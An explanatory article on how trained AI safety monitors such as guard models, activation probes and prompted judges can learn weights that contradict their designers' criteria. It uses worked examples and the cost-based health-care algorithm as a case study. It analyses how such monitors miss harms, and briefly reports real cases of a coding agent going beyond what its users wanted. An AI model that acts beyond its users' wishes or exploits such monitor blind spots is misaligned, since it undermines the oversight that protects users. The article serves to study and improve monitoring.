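# When a Trained Safety Monitor Contradicts Its Designers' Criteria, and When to Use a Hand-Built Rule Instead

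## What a safety monitor learns from and what its designers want

A safety monitor scores an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions for danger and triggers a response when the score is high enough, such as blocking an action or sending it to a person for review. Developers use monitors as a second line of defence, after the model's own training to refuse harmful requests. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) call that training brittle in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. The need for monitors has grown as language models have become agents, meaning models that run in a loop and can do damage directly because they call tools such as a command line, a mailbox or a payment system.

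Some safety monitors are sets of rules that people wrote. Many others learn from examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, and what they learn can conflict with what their designers believe about danger. For instance, a monitor may learn to treat an irreversible action as safer than one that anyone can undo.

### The monitors in use in 2026

A guard model is a language model further trained to read a prompt or a reply and return a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) names Llama Guard, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard as typical examples, along with a newer one, AgentDoG, that reads the whole record of an agent's work. The amount of training data varies widely. *TRACE* (2026) lists 13,997 examples for the first Llama Guard, from 2023, and 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard, from 2026.

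Running a second language model over all traffic costs money. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, put the extra computing for one such pairing at about 25%. As a language model processes a text, it produces long lists of internal numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input instead of the text, which avoids most of the extra computing. Google DeepMind has put probes into its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The probe that Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* has about 350,000 adjustable numbers, far fewer than the model it monitors.

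A prompted judge needs no training of its own. The developer writes instructions for a general-purpose language model, which reads each case and gives a verdict. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, uses one in its "auto mode". According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a judge model checks risky commands before they run against more than twenty written block rules. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, tuned to flag a command when in doubt, and then reasons at length about the commands it flagged.

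Rule sets check an agent's planned tool call against fixed conditions and refuse it if a condition fails, without using a model's judgment at run time. One banking rule that Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested in *NOMOS* allows payments only to parties whom the user named or who appear in the transaction history. In their tests, it stopped every payment to the attacker's account, but it also blocked payment of a legitimate bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. Yu and colleagues had a language model draft their rules from a policy document; in other systems, people write each rule. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a case where such rules made the agent more successful at its task, since they can block mistakes that the agent could not have recovered from. From here on, "hand-built rule" means a scoring formula or set of if-then conditions whose features, weights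 and thresholds people chose without fitting them to labels.

Working systems mix these types. Kramár and colleagues used a probe for the clear cases and a language model for the uncertain 8%. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the error bars were wide. In Claude Code, Anthropic applies users' deny rules before anything reaches the judge model.

### Features, labels and weights

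A feature is a fact about a case that the monitor can use, such as whether a command deletes a file. A label is the recorded answer that the monitor learns to reproduce, such as an annotator's verdict of "unsafe" on that command. Training adjusts the numbers inside the monitor until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. If most deletions in the data are labeled "unsafe", deletion will usually raise the score. The threshold is the score at which the monitor acts, say 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Developers usually set it according to how many false alarms they can tolerate. Pramod and colleagues set it according to how many cases human reviewers have time to check.

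Logistic regression is the simplest trained monitor that shows all of this. It adds up the features, each multiplied by a weight, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here the x's are the features, the b's are the weights (b₀ is a constant), and p is the probability that the case is dangerous. A fitted weight is the importance a feature gets from training on labels.

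A hypothetical monitor for a programming agent uses three features, each counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no: whether the action is irreversible (weight 1.5), whether it reaches outside the user's project (weight 2), and whether the user explicitly asked for it (weight −1). The monitor adds the weighted features to a constant of −4 and converts the sum to a probability with the logistic function. An irreversible action outside the project that the user didn't ask for has a sum of −0.5 and a probability of 0.38. If the user had asked for it, the sum would be −1.5 and the probability 0.18. With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor flags this action only when the user didn't ask for it.

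A positive weight makes "dangerous" more likely, and a negative weight makes it less likely. Because the weights are added up before the squeezing, their sizes are easiest to read as changes in the odds (the probability of "dangerous" divided by the probability of "not dangerous"). The textbook chapter *Logistic Regression* explains that raising a feature by one unit multiplies the odds by e to the power of its weight. Irreversibility, with a weight of 1.5, therefore multiplies the odds by about 4.5, and leaving the project, with a weight of 2, multiplies them by about 7.4. In the chapter's example, which predicts the sex of penguins, bill length has a weight of −0.53, so each extra millimetre multiplies the odds that the bird is female by 0.59.

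The multiplication holds only while every other feature stays the same, so a weight describes what a feature adds beyond what the formula already counts from the others. A weight's size also depends on the feature's units. The weight in the penguin example would be ten times as large if the feature were measured in centimetres instead of millimetres, so people put features on a common scale before comparing their weights.

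Real probes often end with this same formula. Alfano and colleagues' probe, for example, ends by turning a weighted sum into a probability. But the inputs to that sum are unnamed activations, so nobody can look up the weight on "irreversible". With a probe or a guard model, designers have to use the scores it gives different cases to infer how much a consideration counts.

### Measuring a monitor

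Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous. The monitor flags 50, and 15 of those are dangerous.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of dangerous actions that the monitor flags | 15 of 20, or 75% |
| Precision | Share of flagged actions that are dangerous | 15 of 50, or 30% |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless actions that the monitor flags | 35 of 980, or 3.6% |
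| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, which sits nearer the lower one | 0.43 |
| AUROC | Chance that a random dangerous action scores higher than a random harmless one | 0.9 would mean nine such pairs in ten; guessing gives 0.5 |

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It is the only measure in the table that does not depend on the choice of threshold. The table omits plain accuracy because a useless monitor can score well on it when danger is rare, as Google's course page on these metrics explains. The monitor above is right about 960 actions in 1,000, while one that never flagged anything would be right about 980.

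F1, which Pramod and colleagues decline to use, has a related weakness because it changes with how common dangerous actions are in the test set. If half the actions in the set were dangerous, the invented monitor's F1 would rise from 0.43 to 0.84, even with the same recall and false positive rate.

All of these numbers measure agreement with labels. Alfano and colleagues' probe catches 93.1% of harmful passages in test conversations, with its threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a separate validation set. A language model judged which passages were harmful in both the training and test data, and passages it could not firmly classify were left out. So the 93.1% measures how often the probe flags passages that the judge firmly labeled harmful. If the judge labeled some kind of action oddly, the probe could copy those labels without lowering its test score.

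### Where labels come from

Designers want a monitor to track something like the harm an action would do if nobody stepped in. This intended target is often not recorded anywhere. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe the ideal as a group of human experts who review every output, but write that in practice a monitor gets only an approximate signal. The signal used in training is also approximate. Developers use a proxy label in place of the intended target because it is available. Proxy labels have four common sources.

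Annotators read each case and record their conclusion, usually with a written guide at hand. Aegis-Guard, for instance, draws on 15,000 human-annotated examples, according to *ExpGuard* (2026). Annotators differ even after agreeing on the guide. For *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how agents handle risk, annotators from a six-person pool labelled agents' thoughts and actions. They were unanimous on 165 items, reached only a majority on 67 and tied on 11.

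A label from a model judge records what a language model concluded from a policy. Model judges now do much of the labelling because they are fast. Alfano and colleagues needed labels for more than a million passages. For *PlanGuard* (2026), a monitor for robot plans, three models voted on each case, and experts who relabelled 1% of the data agreed with the vote 96% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also had models write the examples, generating about 70,000 prompts from a document that sets out permitted and forbidden content.

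Logged incidents are harms or near misses that somebody noticed and wrote up. They are closer to real events than any annotation, but they are scarce. Anthropic's test set of real cases in which Claude Code went beyond what its user wanted has 52 entries. Some come from sessions where an employee refused the action, and others were discovered later. The auto-mode judge missed 17% of them, though with so few cases, each one changes that figure by about two percentage points.

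Past decisions record what people did when a system asked them, and a product can collect them at no extra cost. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. To test how reliable such approvals are, the company gave 1,053 paid testers coding sessions in which it had replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests, so the same command was more likely to be labeled acceptable if it appeared late. Anthropic was arguing for its own judge model, which blocked 89% of the same commands, and people in a mock environment have less to lose than people on their own machines. Even so, a monitor that learned to reproduce decisions like these would let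 most of the dangerous commands through.

### Criteria, and three ways to contradict them

Stated criteria are what the designers have said should make a case count as more or less dangerous, including which considerations outrank others. For example, they might say that irreversible actions need more scrutiny. In its guidance on Claude's behavior, Anthropic lists the probability of harm, its severity (including how reversible it is), the number of people affected and their vulnerability. Anthropic also says that direct harms are generally worse than harms that come about through someone else's free choice, but it doesn't give numbers for any of these criteria.

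Other documents are more definite. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades an agent's actions on a scale based on their reversibility, whether they affect anything beyond the user's own objects, and whether they give anyone new powers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts actions into twelve classes by reversibility and consequence, with wire transfers and regulatory filings near the top. Judging by possible actions alone, it therefore rates an unsupervised agent that can only read data as less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval.

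A contradiction is a fitted weight, or a ranking of cases produced by that weight, that conflicts with a stated criterion. It can take three forms, all of which occur in the invented monitor.

Suppose training had given irreversibility a weight of −1.5 instead of 1.5. Making an action irreversible would then cut the odds of "dangerous" to less than a quarter of what they were. In a formula with named features, anyone can spot the wrong sign by reading the weights.

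**A monitor can rank two considerations in the wrong order.** Suppose the designers hold that irreversibility matters more than leaving the project. The original weights, 1.5 for irreversibility and 2 for leaving the project, both have the right sign. But an unrequested irreversible action inside the project scores 0.08, while an unrequested reversible one outside it scores 0.12, so the monitor ranks the pair backwards. Anthropic found something similar in its prompted judge. In most of the misses its staff examined, the judge had identified the danger but then treated a vague remark from the user as consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a set of proposed code changes) does not authorise overwriting the project's history.

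**A criterion may have almost no weight.** If irreversibility had a weight of 0.05, it would raise the odds by about 5%, and the monitor would in effect ignore it. This problem is easy to overlook because the weight has the right sign. It can be harmless if the formula contains another feature that carries nearly the same information, such as "no backup exists", because the monitor may be relying on that feature instead.

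When labels contradict the designers' criteria, either could be wrong. The labels may reflect knowledge the designers lacked. Pramod and colleagues point out that any safety specification is incomplete, since nobody can list every harmful intent in advance. But the labels may also reflect little more than a tired user's habit of clicking "approve". Designers need a way to choose among collecting different labels, restricting what training may do with them, setting the weights by hand, and giving up the criterion.

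## How training on labels produces weights that contradict the criteria

The right remedy depends on why the weight is wrong. The labels may differ from the intended target in a way that correlates with one of the features, or the labels may be correct and the problem may be the choice of features or the amount of data.

### How label error shifts a weight

The effect is easiest to see in linear regression, which predicts the label as a plain weighted sum of the features, without the squeezing step of logistic regression. It picks the weights that make the squared errors as small as possible. With plenty of data, those weights are

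w = Var(X)⁻¹ Cov(X, L)

where L is the label. Cov(X, L) lists how strongly each feature rises and falls with the label. Var(X) holds the amount by which each feature varies and the overlap between features. Multiplying by its inverse takes the overlap out, so each weight reflects only what its own feature adds.

Now write the proxy label as the intended target plus an error, L = Y + B. Here Y is 1 if the action would do harm when nobody steps in, and 0 otherwise. B is −1 where the label misses a harm, +1 where it marks a harmless action as harmful, and 0 where label and target agree. Covariances add up, so the weights split in two:

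w = Var(X)⁻¹ Cov(X, Y) + Var(X)⁻¹ Cov(X, B)

The term with Y is the weight that perfect labels would give, and the term with B is the shift that the label errors cause. A weight changes sign when the shift has the opposite sign and is larger in magnitude than the weight from perfect labels.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 2,000 are irreversible. If nobody stepped in, 10% of the irreversible actions and 2% of the reversible ones would do harm. If the labels are correct, a linear model with irreversibility as its only feature gives that feature a weight equal to the difference between the two rates, 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08. Label errors shift the weight by the difference between the average errors in the two groups. If 90% of the harmful irreversible actions are labeled harmless and every other label is correct, the average error is −0.09 for irreversible actions and 0 for reversible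 ones. The weight becomes 0.08 − 0.09 = −0.01.

Logistic regression has no equally simple formula for the shift. But with a single yes-or-no feature, its weight always has the same sign as the linear weight, because both compare the same two rates. In this example, the logistic weight is +1.69 with perfect labels and −0.70 with faulty labels.

In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) modelled a biased label as the true label Y plus a bias B. To test this model, they used 1,112 applications to a master's programme and treated the admissions officers' scores, on a scale from 4 to 20, as the truth. They raised the men's scores by b points on average, lowered the women's by the same amount, and trained models on the altered scores. The models weren't given gender but could infer it almost perfectly from the numbers that encoded the application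 texts. The theory predicted that each point of b would add about 1.8 points to the gap between male and female versions of the same application, and the measured gap broadly matched this prediction. At b = 2.5, a policy of admitting the top fifth of applicants admitted almost no women. The match was close because the models were a variant of linear regression, and it can be looser for other types of model.

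Purely random mistakes do less damage, but they still matter when the label is a yes or a no. *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*, by Meyer and Mittag, cites an earlier result that when errors are unrelated to the features, the effects in the observed data are smaller than the true ones by a fraction equal to the sum of the two error rates. If annotators mislabel a random 10% of harmful actions and a random 10% of harmless ones, the 8-point gap between irreversible and reversible actions shrinks to 6.4 points, and the logistic weight falls from 1.69 to 0.51. The weight keeps its sign as long as the two error rates add up to less than 100%.

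Errors in real records are often not random. Bound, Brown and colleagues compared people's survey answers about their earnings with Social Security records and found that the errors were negatively correlated with true earnings. This correlation biases any regression that predicts earnings from the survey answers.

### Labels that measure something else

Sometimes a label accurately records the wrong quantity, as when a health-care algorithm predicted patients' costs instead of their medical needs. Users' approvals and rejections of a programming agent's proposals have the same defect when they are used as labels for danger. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of the requests to take a particular action. Users presumably reject many plans because they want the work done differently, and a plan changes nothing until the agent carries it out.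 But a monitor trained on all these decisions, with every rejection counted as "dangerous", would give the feature "this is a plan" a weight of about +3, which multiplies its estimated odds of danger by about 20.

When a label contains little information about danger, a small change in users' behavior can also flip the sign of a weight. Suppose the users in the invented example refuse 13.6% of harmful actions, the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers refused planted commands, and 3% of harmless ones. They then refuse 4.1% of irreversible actions and 3.2% of reversible ones, and the weight on irreversibility drops from 1.69 to 0.24. If a stream of small file edits annoys them slightly and they refuse 4% of harmless reversible actions instead of 3%, their refusal rate for reversible actions rises to 4.2% and the weight turns negative.

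### Harm that earlier safeguards prevented

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One of its methods learned if-then rules from patient records, including the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. The records of who died were accurate, but they showed deaths after treatment, and the project needed each patient's risk before anyone had decided on treatment. A hospital that followed the rule could have sent home some of the patients who most needed to be admitted.

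Logistic regression also gave asthma a negative weight, which the researchers could fix by setting the weight to zero or making it positive. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in a neural network, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive care and so appear to be at low risk.

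That worry turned out to be reasonable. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer type of model that people can read on 14,199 patients from the project. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not found. The researchers suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, received earlier and more aggressive care, but they had not yet confirmed it.

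Human review can skew an agent's incident log in the same way that intensive care skewed the pneumonia records. In the invented example, reviewers check every irreversible action and stop 90% of the harmful ones, while reversible actions go ahead unchecked.

| | Irreversible | Reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Harmful if nobody steps in | 200 (10%) | 160 (2%) |
| Harmful actions that reviewers stop | 180 | 0 |
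| Recorded incidents | 20 (1%) | 160 (2%) |

The logistic weight on irreversibility is the log odds of a positive label for irreversible actions minus the log odds for reversible ones. With perfect labels, it is ln(0.10/0.90) − ln(0.02/0.98) = +1.69, so irreversibility multiplies the odds of harm by about 5.4. With recorded incidents as labels, it is ln(0.01/0.99) − ln(0.02/0.98) = −0.70, so irreversibility cuts the odds of a recorded incident by about half.

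If reviewers stop a share s of the harmful irreversible actions, the recorded harm rate for irreversible actions is 0.10 × (1 − s). When s is 80%, this equals the reversible rate of 0.02, so the weight is zero and irreversibility has no effect on the monitor's output. When s is higher, the weight is negative. The share needed to make the weight negative depends on how much more likely irreversible actions are to do harm. It would be just over 50% if they were twice as likely as reversible actions to do harm, and just over 90% if they were ten times as likely.

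Anthropic's auto-mode judge blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its test, which is above the 80% mark. The human testers blocked 13.6%, which would only have lowered the weight from 1.69 to 1.53. A high block rate flips the sign only if the checking concentrates on irreversible actions. A safeguard that stopped 89% of the harm from both kinds of action would lower both recorded rates together and leave the weight at about 1.62.

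Developers have good reasons to concentrate review on the actions they consider dangerous. Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside the user's project without consulting the judge, because users can review those edits through version control. According to Anthropic, only actions that could do real damage reach the judge. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 80% of the tool calls on the company's public interface come from agents with at least one safeguard. About 73% appear to have a human involved in some way, which is an upper bound because the model that classified the calls sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. A team that assigns reviewers according to its own criteria keeps much of the evidence for those criteria out of its incident log.

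An ordinary test would not reveal the problem. Suppose the team can flag only 2,000 actions. The trained monitor gives all 8,000 reversible actions the same score, which is higher than the score for irreversible ones, so it flags a random quarter of the reversible actions. The hand-built rule "flag irreversible actions" uses all its flags on irreversible ones.

| Method | Recorded incidents caught, with review in place | Harmful actions caught, with review removed |
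|---|---|---|
| Trained monitor, flags reversible actions | 40 of 180 | 40 of 360 |
| Rule, flags irreversible actions | 20 of 180 | 200 of 360 |

On the recorded incidents, the monitor has twice the rule's recall and an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.45 for the rule. Once the company removes the review, the rule catches five times as many harmful actions as the monitor. On all 360 harms, the rule's AUROC is 0.68 and the monitor's is 0.32, which is worse than random guessing.

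The company could have the same problem even if it kept its reviewers. Suppose the trained monitor chooses which 2,000 actions they see, and they stop 90% of the harmful actions they check. They would stop 36 harmful actions instead of 180, and the number that get through would rise from 180 to 324.

### The question that the negative weight answers

The weight of −0.70 is correct for finding where harm still gets through while review stays in place. For a company that wants a second check behind its reviewers, the trained monitor is better than the rule because it would find 40 of the harms that the reviewers miss, while the rule would find 20. Caruana (2022), in slides for a talk, draws the same distinction for pneumonia. The unrepaired model suits a health insurer, but it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical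 Applications Such As Health Care*, asthmatic patients have a lower risk only if doctors treat them quickly and aggressively.

van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, give these purposes separate definitions. A model can estimate the risk under current practice, in which some patients will start treatment along the way. Or it can estimate the risk if a patient never received the treatment. Their example is QRISK3, which predicts heart attacks and strokes over ten years. Its developers started with people who were not taking statins and ignored the fact that some began taking them later. A doctor who mistakes QRISK3's estimate for the untreated risk will think some patients safer than they are and may prescribe too few statins. Of the quantities that van Geloven and colleagues compare, only the untreated risk can guide the decision to start treatment.

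It is also the hardest to estimate, because researchers need to have measured whatever influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and some patients of every kind must have gone untreated. In the agent example, reviewers see every irreversible action, so the log has no irreversible actions that ran without review, and statistical adjustment of the incident counts can't supply them. The team would need to get this data another way, such as by letting some actions run unchecked in a copy of the system where they can do no damage.

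An easier repair is to count every action that reviewers stopped as an incident, which van Geloven and colleagues call a composite outcome. If the reviewers stop only harmful actions, this restores the true rate of 10%. If they also stop 5% of the harmless irreversible actions, that adds 90 cases and raises the rate to 14.5%, which then partly measures how cautious the reviewers are. Caruana and colleagues object similarly to relabelling all asthmatic patients as deaths, since that would confuse care with death. A composite outcome also depends on the current review policy, so van Geloven and colleagues advise against using one to decide whom to treat. For a monitor, it at least keeps the prevented harms in the data. Anthropic's set of 52 real cases works this way, since it includes actions that an employee refused.

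Even a team that starts with good labels can run into this problem when it retrains. Suppose its monitor starts with a weight of +1.69 on irreversibility and, once deployed, blocks 90% of the harmful irreversible actions. The next incident log shows harm rates of 1% for irreversible actions and 2% for reversible ones, and retraining on that log changes the weight to −0.70. The retrained monitor would let harmful irreversible actions through until they had caused enough damage to turn the weight positive again. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes the same problem in medicine, where clinicians respond to a model's predictions and so change the outcomes in later data. The paper recommends models that estimate a patient's outcome under a specified treatment, ideally trained on data from randomised trials.

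### Missing and overlapping features

A weight can also have an unexpected sign when every label is correct. Suppose the agent does most of its irreversible work in disposable test environments, where little can go wrong, and most of its reversible work on live systems. In this second example, the labels record all harm, and nobody intervenes.

| Harmful actions | Test environment | Live system | Both together |
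|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | 18 of 1,800 (1%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 38 of 2,000 (1.9%) |
| Reversible | 10 of 2,000 (0.5%) | 240 of 6,000 (4%) | 250 of 8,000 (3.1%) |

Irreversible actions are more dangerous than reversible ones both inside and outside test environments. But they are less dangerous overall, because so many of them happen in test environments, where actions are less dangerous. If the monitor has no feature for the environment, its weight on irreversibility is −0.51. Adding that feature makes the weight positive, between 0.70 and 0.98. Designers who say that irreversible actions deserve more scrutiny usually mean "other things being equal", but a monitor can only control for things it has features for.

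Isley and colleagues found this effect in their admissions data. Before they added any bias to the scores, their model rated the male version of an application 0.64 points below the female version, with a margin of error of 0.56. The officers' scores did not seem to be the cause, because the researchers found no significant difference between men's and women's scores after adjusting for several hundred measures the officers considered relevant. Their explanation is that the encoded texts missed some relevant facts that correlate with gender, so the model used gender as a stand-in.

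Isley and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an Amazon hiring algorithm that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Most people blamed biased hiring decisions in the training data, but missing features could have produced the same penalty. They add that the two causes often have indistinguishable effects in practice, so a weight with the wrong sign does not prove that the labels are bad.

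Adding features does not always make the signs of the weights easier to interpret. Suppose harm has a correlation of 0.2 with irreversibility and 0.3 with "no backup exists", and the two features have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. In a linear model with all variables on a common scale, "no backup" then has a weight of 0.39 and irreversibility a weight of −0.11. Irreversible actions are still more harmful on average, but the negative weight means they are slightly less harmful than one would expect from the missing backup alone. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature and retraining can change what their pneumonia model shows for the remaining features.

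Overlap can also combine with label error. If the labels understate harm on live systems and the monitor has no feature for live systems, the error shifts the weights of features that correlate with live systems. Isley and colleagues give an admissions example in which women do more public service. Labels biased against women can then lower the weight on public service, even though it is a legitimate reason to admit someone.

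### Too few cases

Chance alone can reverse the sign of a feature's weight when the data contain few examples of that feature. In the pneumonia model, the risk of death seems to fall after age 100. Caruana and colleagues think this drop is probably not real, because the data include very few patients aged 95 or older and the error bars are wide enough to be consistent with a constant risk.

Irreversible actions are much rarer in practice than in the invented example. Anthropic studied nearly a million tool calls and classified only 0.8% as irreversible. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 actions would contain about eight. If each has a 10% chance of being harmful, there is a 43% chance that none of the eight is harmful. Training would then push the weight on irreversibility down without limit, even if every label were correct. If the software penalises large weights, the weight would stop falling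 but would usually still end up negative.

Review makes the shortage worse. Among 10,000 actions, about 80 would be irreversible and eight harmful. If reviewers stopped 90% of the harmful ones, the team could expect fewer than one recorded incident. Anthropic says its own set of real cases is small for a similar reason. For each case, Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone has to capture and label the attempt.

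Developers can generate artificial cases, but those sets are often small too. *NEXUS* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that use tools. Its logistic regression scores a plan on nine features, including whether the plan contains an irreversible step. The developers fitted the weights on about 240 of the benchmark's 428 synthetic cases and kept the rest for validation, testing and calibration. They use the score to decide when to escalate a case, not as the main means of detection. In *G-CARB* (2026), by contrast, the developers set the weights by hand before running their tests, adding 0.24 for an irreversible action and 0.35 for a financial one. Because these weights aren't fitted to data, a small dataset can't make the weight for irreversible actions negative, though 0.24 may still be too high or too low.

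The concern that training can override an expert predates all of these systems. *The Automatic Training of Rule Bases that Use Numerical Uncertainty Representations* (Caruana, 1987) proposed automatically tuning the weights in expert systems, which are programs built from if-then rules that a specialist supplies. The test system had about 50 rules, each linking a feature to a class. Every trained version classified cases more accurately than the best version the expert had tuned by hand. The expert had thought such simple rules could not perform that well.

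Even so, Caruana warned that training can discard the expert's knowledge. It can cut a rule's weight to zero, which has the same effect as deleting the rule. He was concerned about cases that the expert had considered but that the training data barely covered or the performance measure did not properly reflect. He did not think an expert's weights should be preferred to trained weights that perform much better. He suggested that experts might restrict some rules to counting only for or only against a conclusion, an early form of sign constraint. His most accurate trained system started from the expert's best estimates.

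## Choosing the label: evidence from health care and other fields

The health-care algorithm that predicted costs instead of medical needs is the best-documented case of a badly chosen label. Its developers followed common industry practice, and the algorithm passed the usual tests. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, 2019) found the problem because they had the algorithm's inputs, scores and label, along with separate records of how sick the patients were.

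### The cost algorithm

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and attention from dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so an algorithm picks the candidates. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their doctors to consider enrolling them.

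The algorithm's features came from a year of insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the later health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, using data from 2013 to 2015.

At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results also showed that, among patients with the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function.

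The gap came from the difference between needing care and receiving it. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the researchers considered other explanations, such as poor transport, distrust of the health system and doctors' biases. Whatever the causes, a model that predicted spending accurately would understate how sick Black patients were.

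The algorithm looked fair when judged on cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A score is calibrated across groups when people with the same score have the same average outcome, regardless of group. The algorithm's score was roughly calibrated for cost but badly miscalibrated for illness.

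Inspecting the model would not have helped much either. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) argues that an explanation of the model's scores would probably have highlighted past costs without exposing the unequal access to care behind them. A large positive weight on past costs looks normal in a model that predicts future costs. Label-choice bias, the systematic error caused by a difference between the proxy label and the intended target, can therefore be serious even when no weight looks wrong.

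The study's most quoted result comes from a simulation in which removing the disparity raised the share of Black patients among the automatic candidates from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers swapped a White patient just above the threshold with a Black patient just below it if the Black patient had more chronic illnesses, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the 46.5% to changing the label from cost to illness, but the models that Obermeyer and colleagues trained on illness produced a much lower share.

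### Three labels for the same patients

To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers trained three models that differed only in the label they predicted. They used two-thirds of the data for training and the rest for testing. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
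|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label. Obermeyer and colleagues emphasise that the models performed similarly overall while the share of Black patients varied widely. But the illness model captured 41% more of the illness than the cost model, which is a large gain if the programme exists to treat illness.

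Doctors had the final say on enrollment, but they corrected the ranking only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Picking patients at random from the same score bands would have produced 18.3%, a difference that chance could explain, while picking those with the worst predicted health in each band would have produced 26.9%. Designers of a safety monitor should not assume that the people who review its flags will correct its ranking.

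The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. In that group, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. The two teams kept the features and the training process but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, so changing only the label reduced this one measure of bias by 84% in a trial version.

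### Later analyses and objections

In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues accept the finding about cost but object to the common practice of arguing about bias by comparing how often an algorithm selects people from each group. Groups can differ in risk, and forcing the rates to match can hurt everyone. In their lung cancer example, screening is worthwhile for people whose risk is above 2%. A policy that screened every group at the White rate of 62% would screen Asian patients with a risk of 1.2% and turn away Black patients with a risk of 2.5%. By this standard, the evidence of bias is that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, and the jump from 17.7% to 46.5% is not evidence by itself.

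A second analysis, *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023), found that the programme affected the label. It used a synthetic copy of the data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. It divided patients into high and low groups at the 55th percentile of cost, and again at the 55th percentile of chronic illness. In the whole population, 38% of the sicker patients had low costs, compared with 13% among the 452 patients in the programme. Errors in the other direction were more common in the programme, where 64% of the healthier patients had high costs, compared with 37% overall.

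The gap probably arose because closer supervision costs money, but the hospital did not enroll patients at random, so other differences might explain it. The main finding still holds, because Obermeyer and colleagues had checked whether the programme affected Black and White patients differently and found no sign that it did. The result complicates the earlier safety-monitor example, in which reviewers prevented harm and so kept it out of the log. Reviewers also notice more in the actions they examine, so the same review can add incidents that would otherwise go unrecorded.

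### Stating the target first

*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) turns these lessons into a procedure. An organisation lists its algorithms, including simple rule-based scores, screens each one for bias, retrains or retires the biased ones, and makes someone responsible for repeating the process. A hand-built rule has no training label, but people can still compare it with its target.

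Screening starts by identifying the ideal target, which is what the algorithm should predict. The playbook describes a hospital team whose leader calls its algorithm a "risk engine" and is confused when asked which variable it predicts. The developer's promotional material shows that the actual target is next year's costs. To find the ideal target, the investigator asks which decision the algorithm supports. The team uses it to choose patients for extra help, so the ideal target is health needs that extra help could change.

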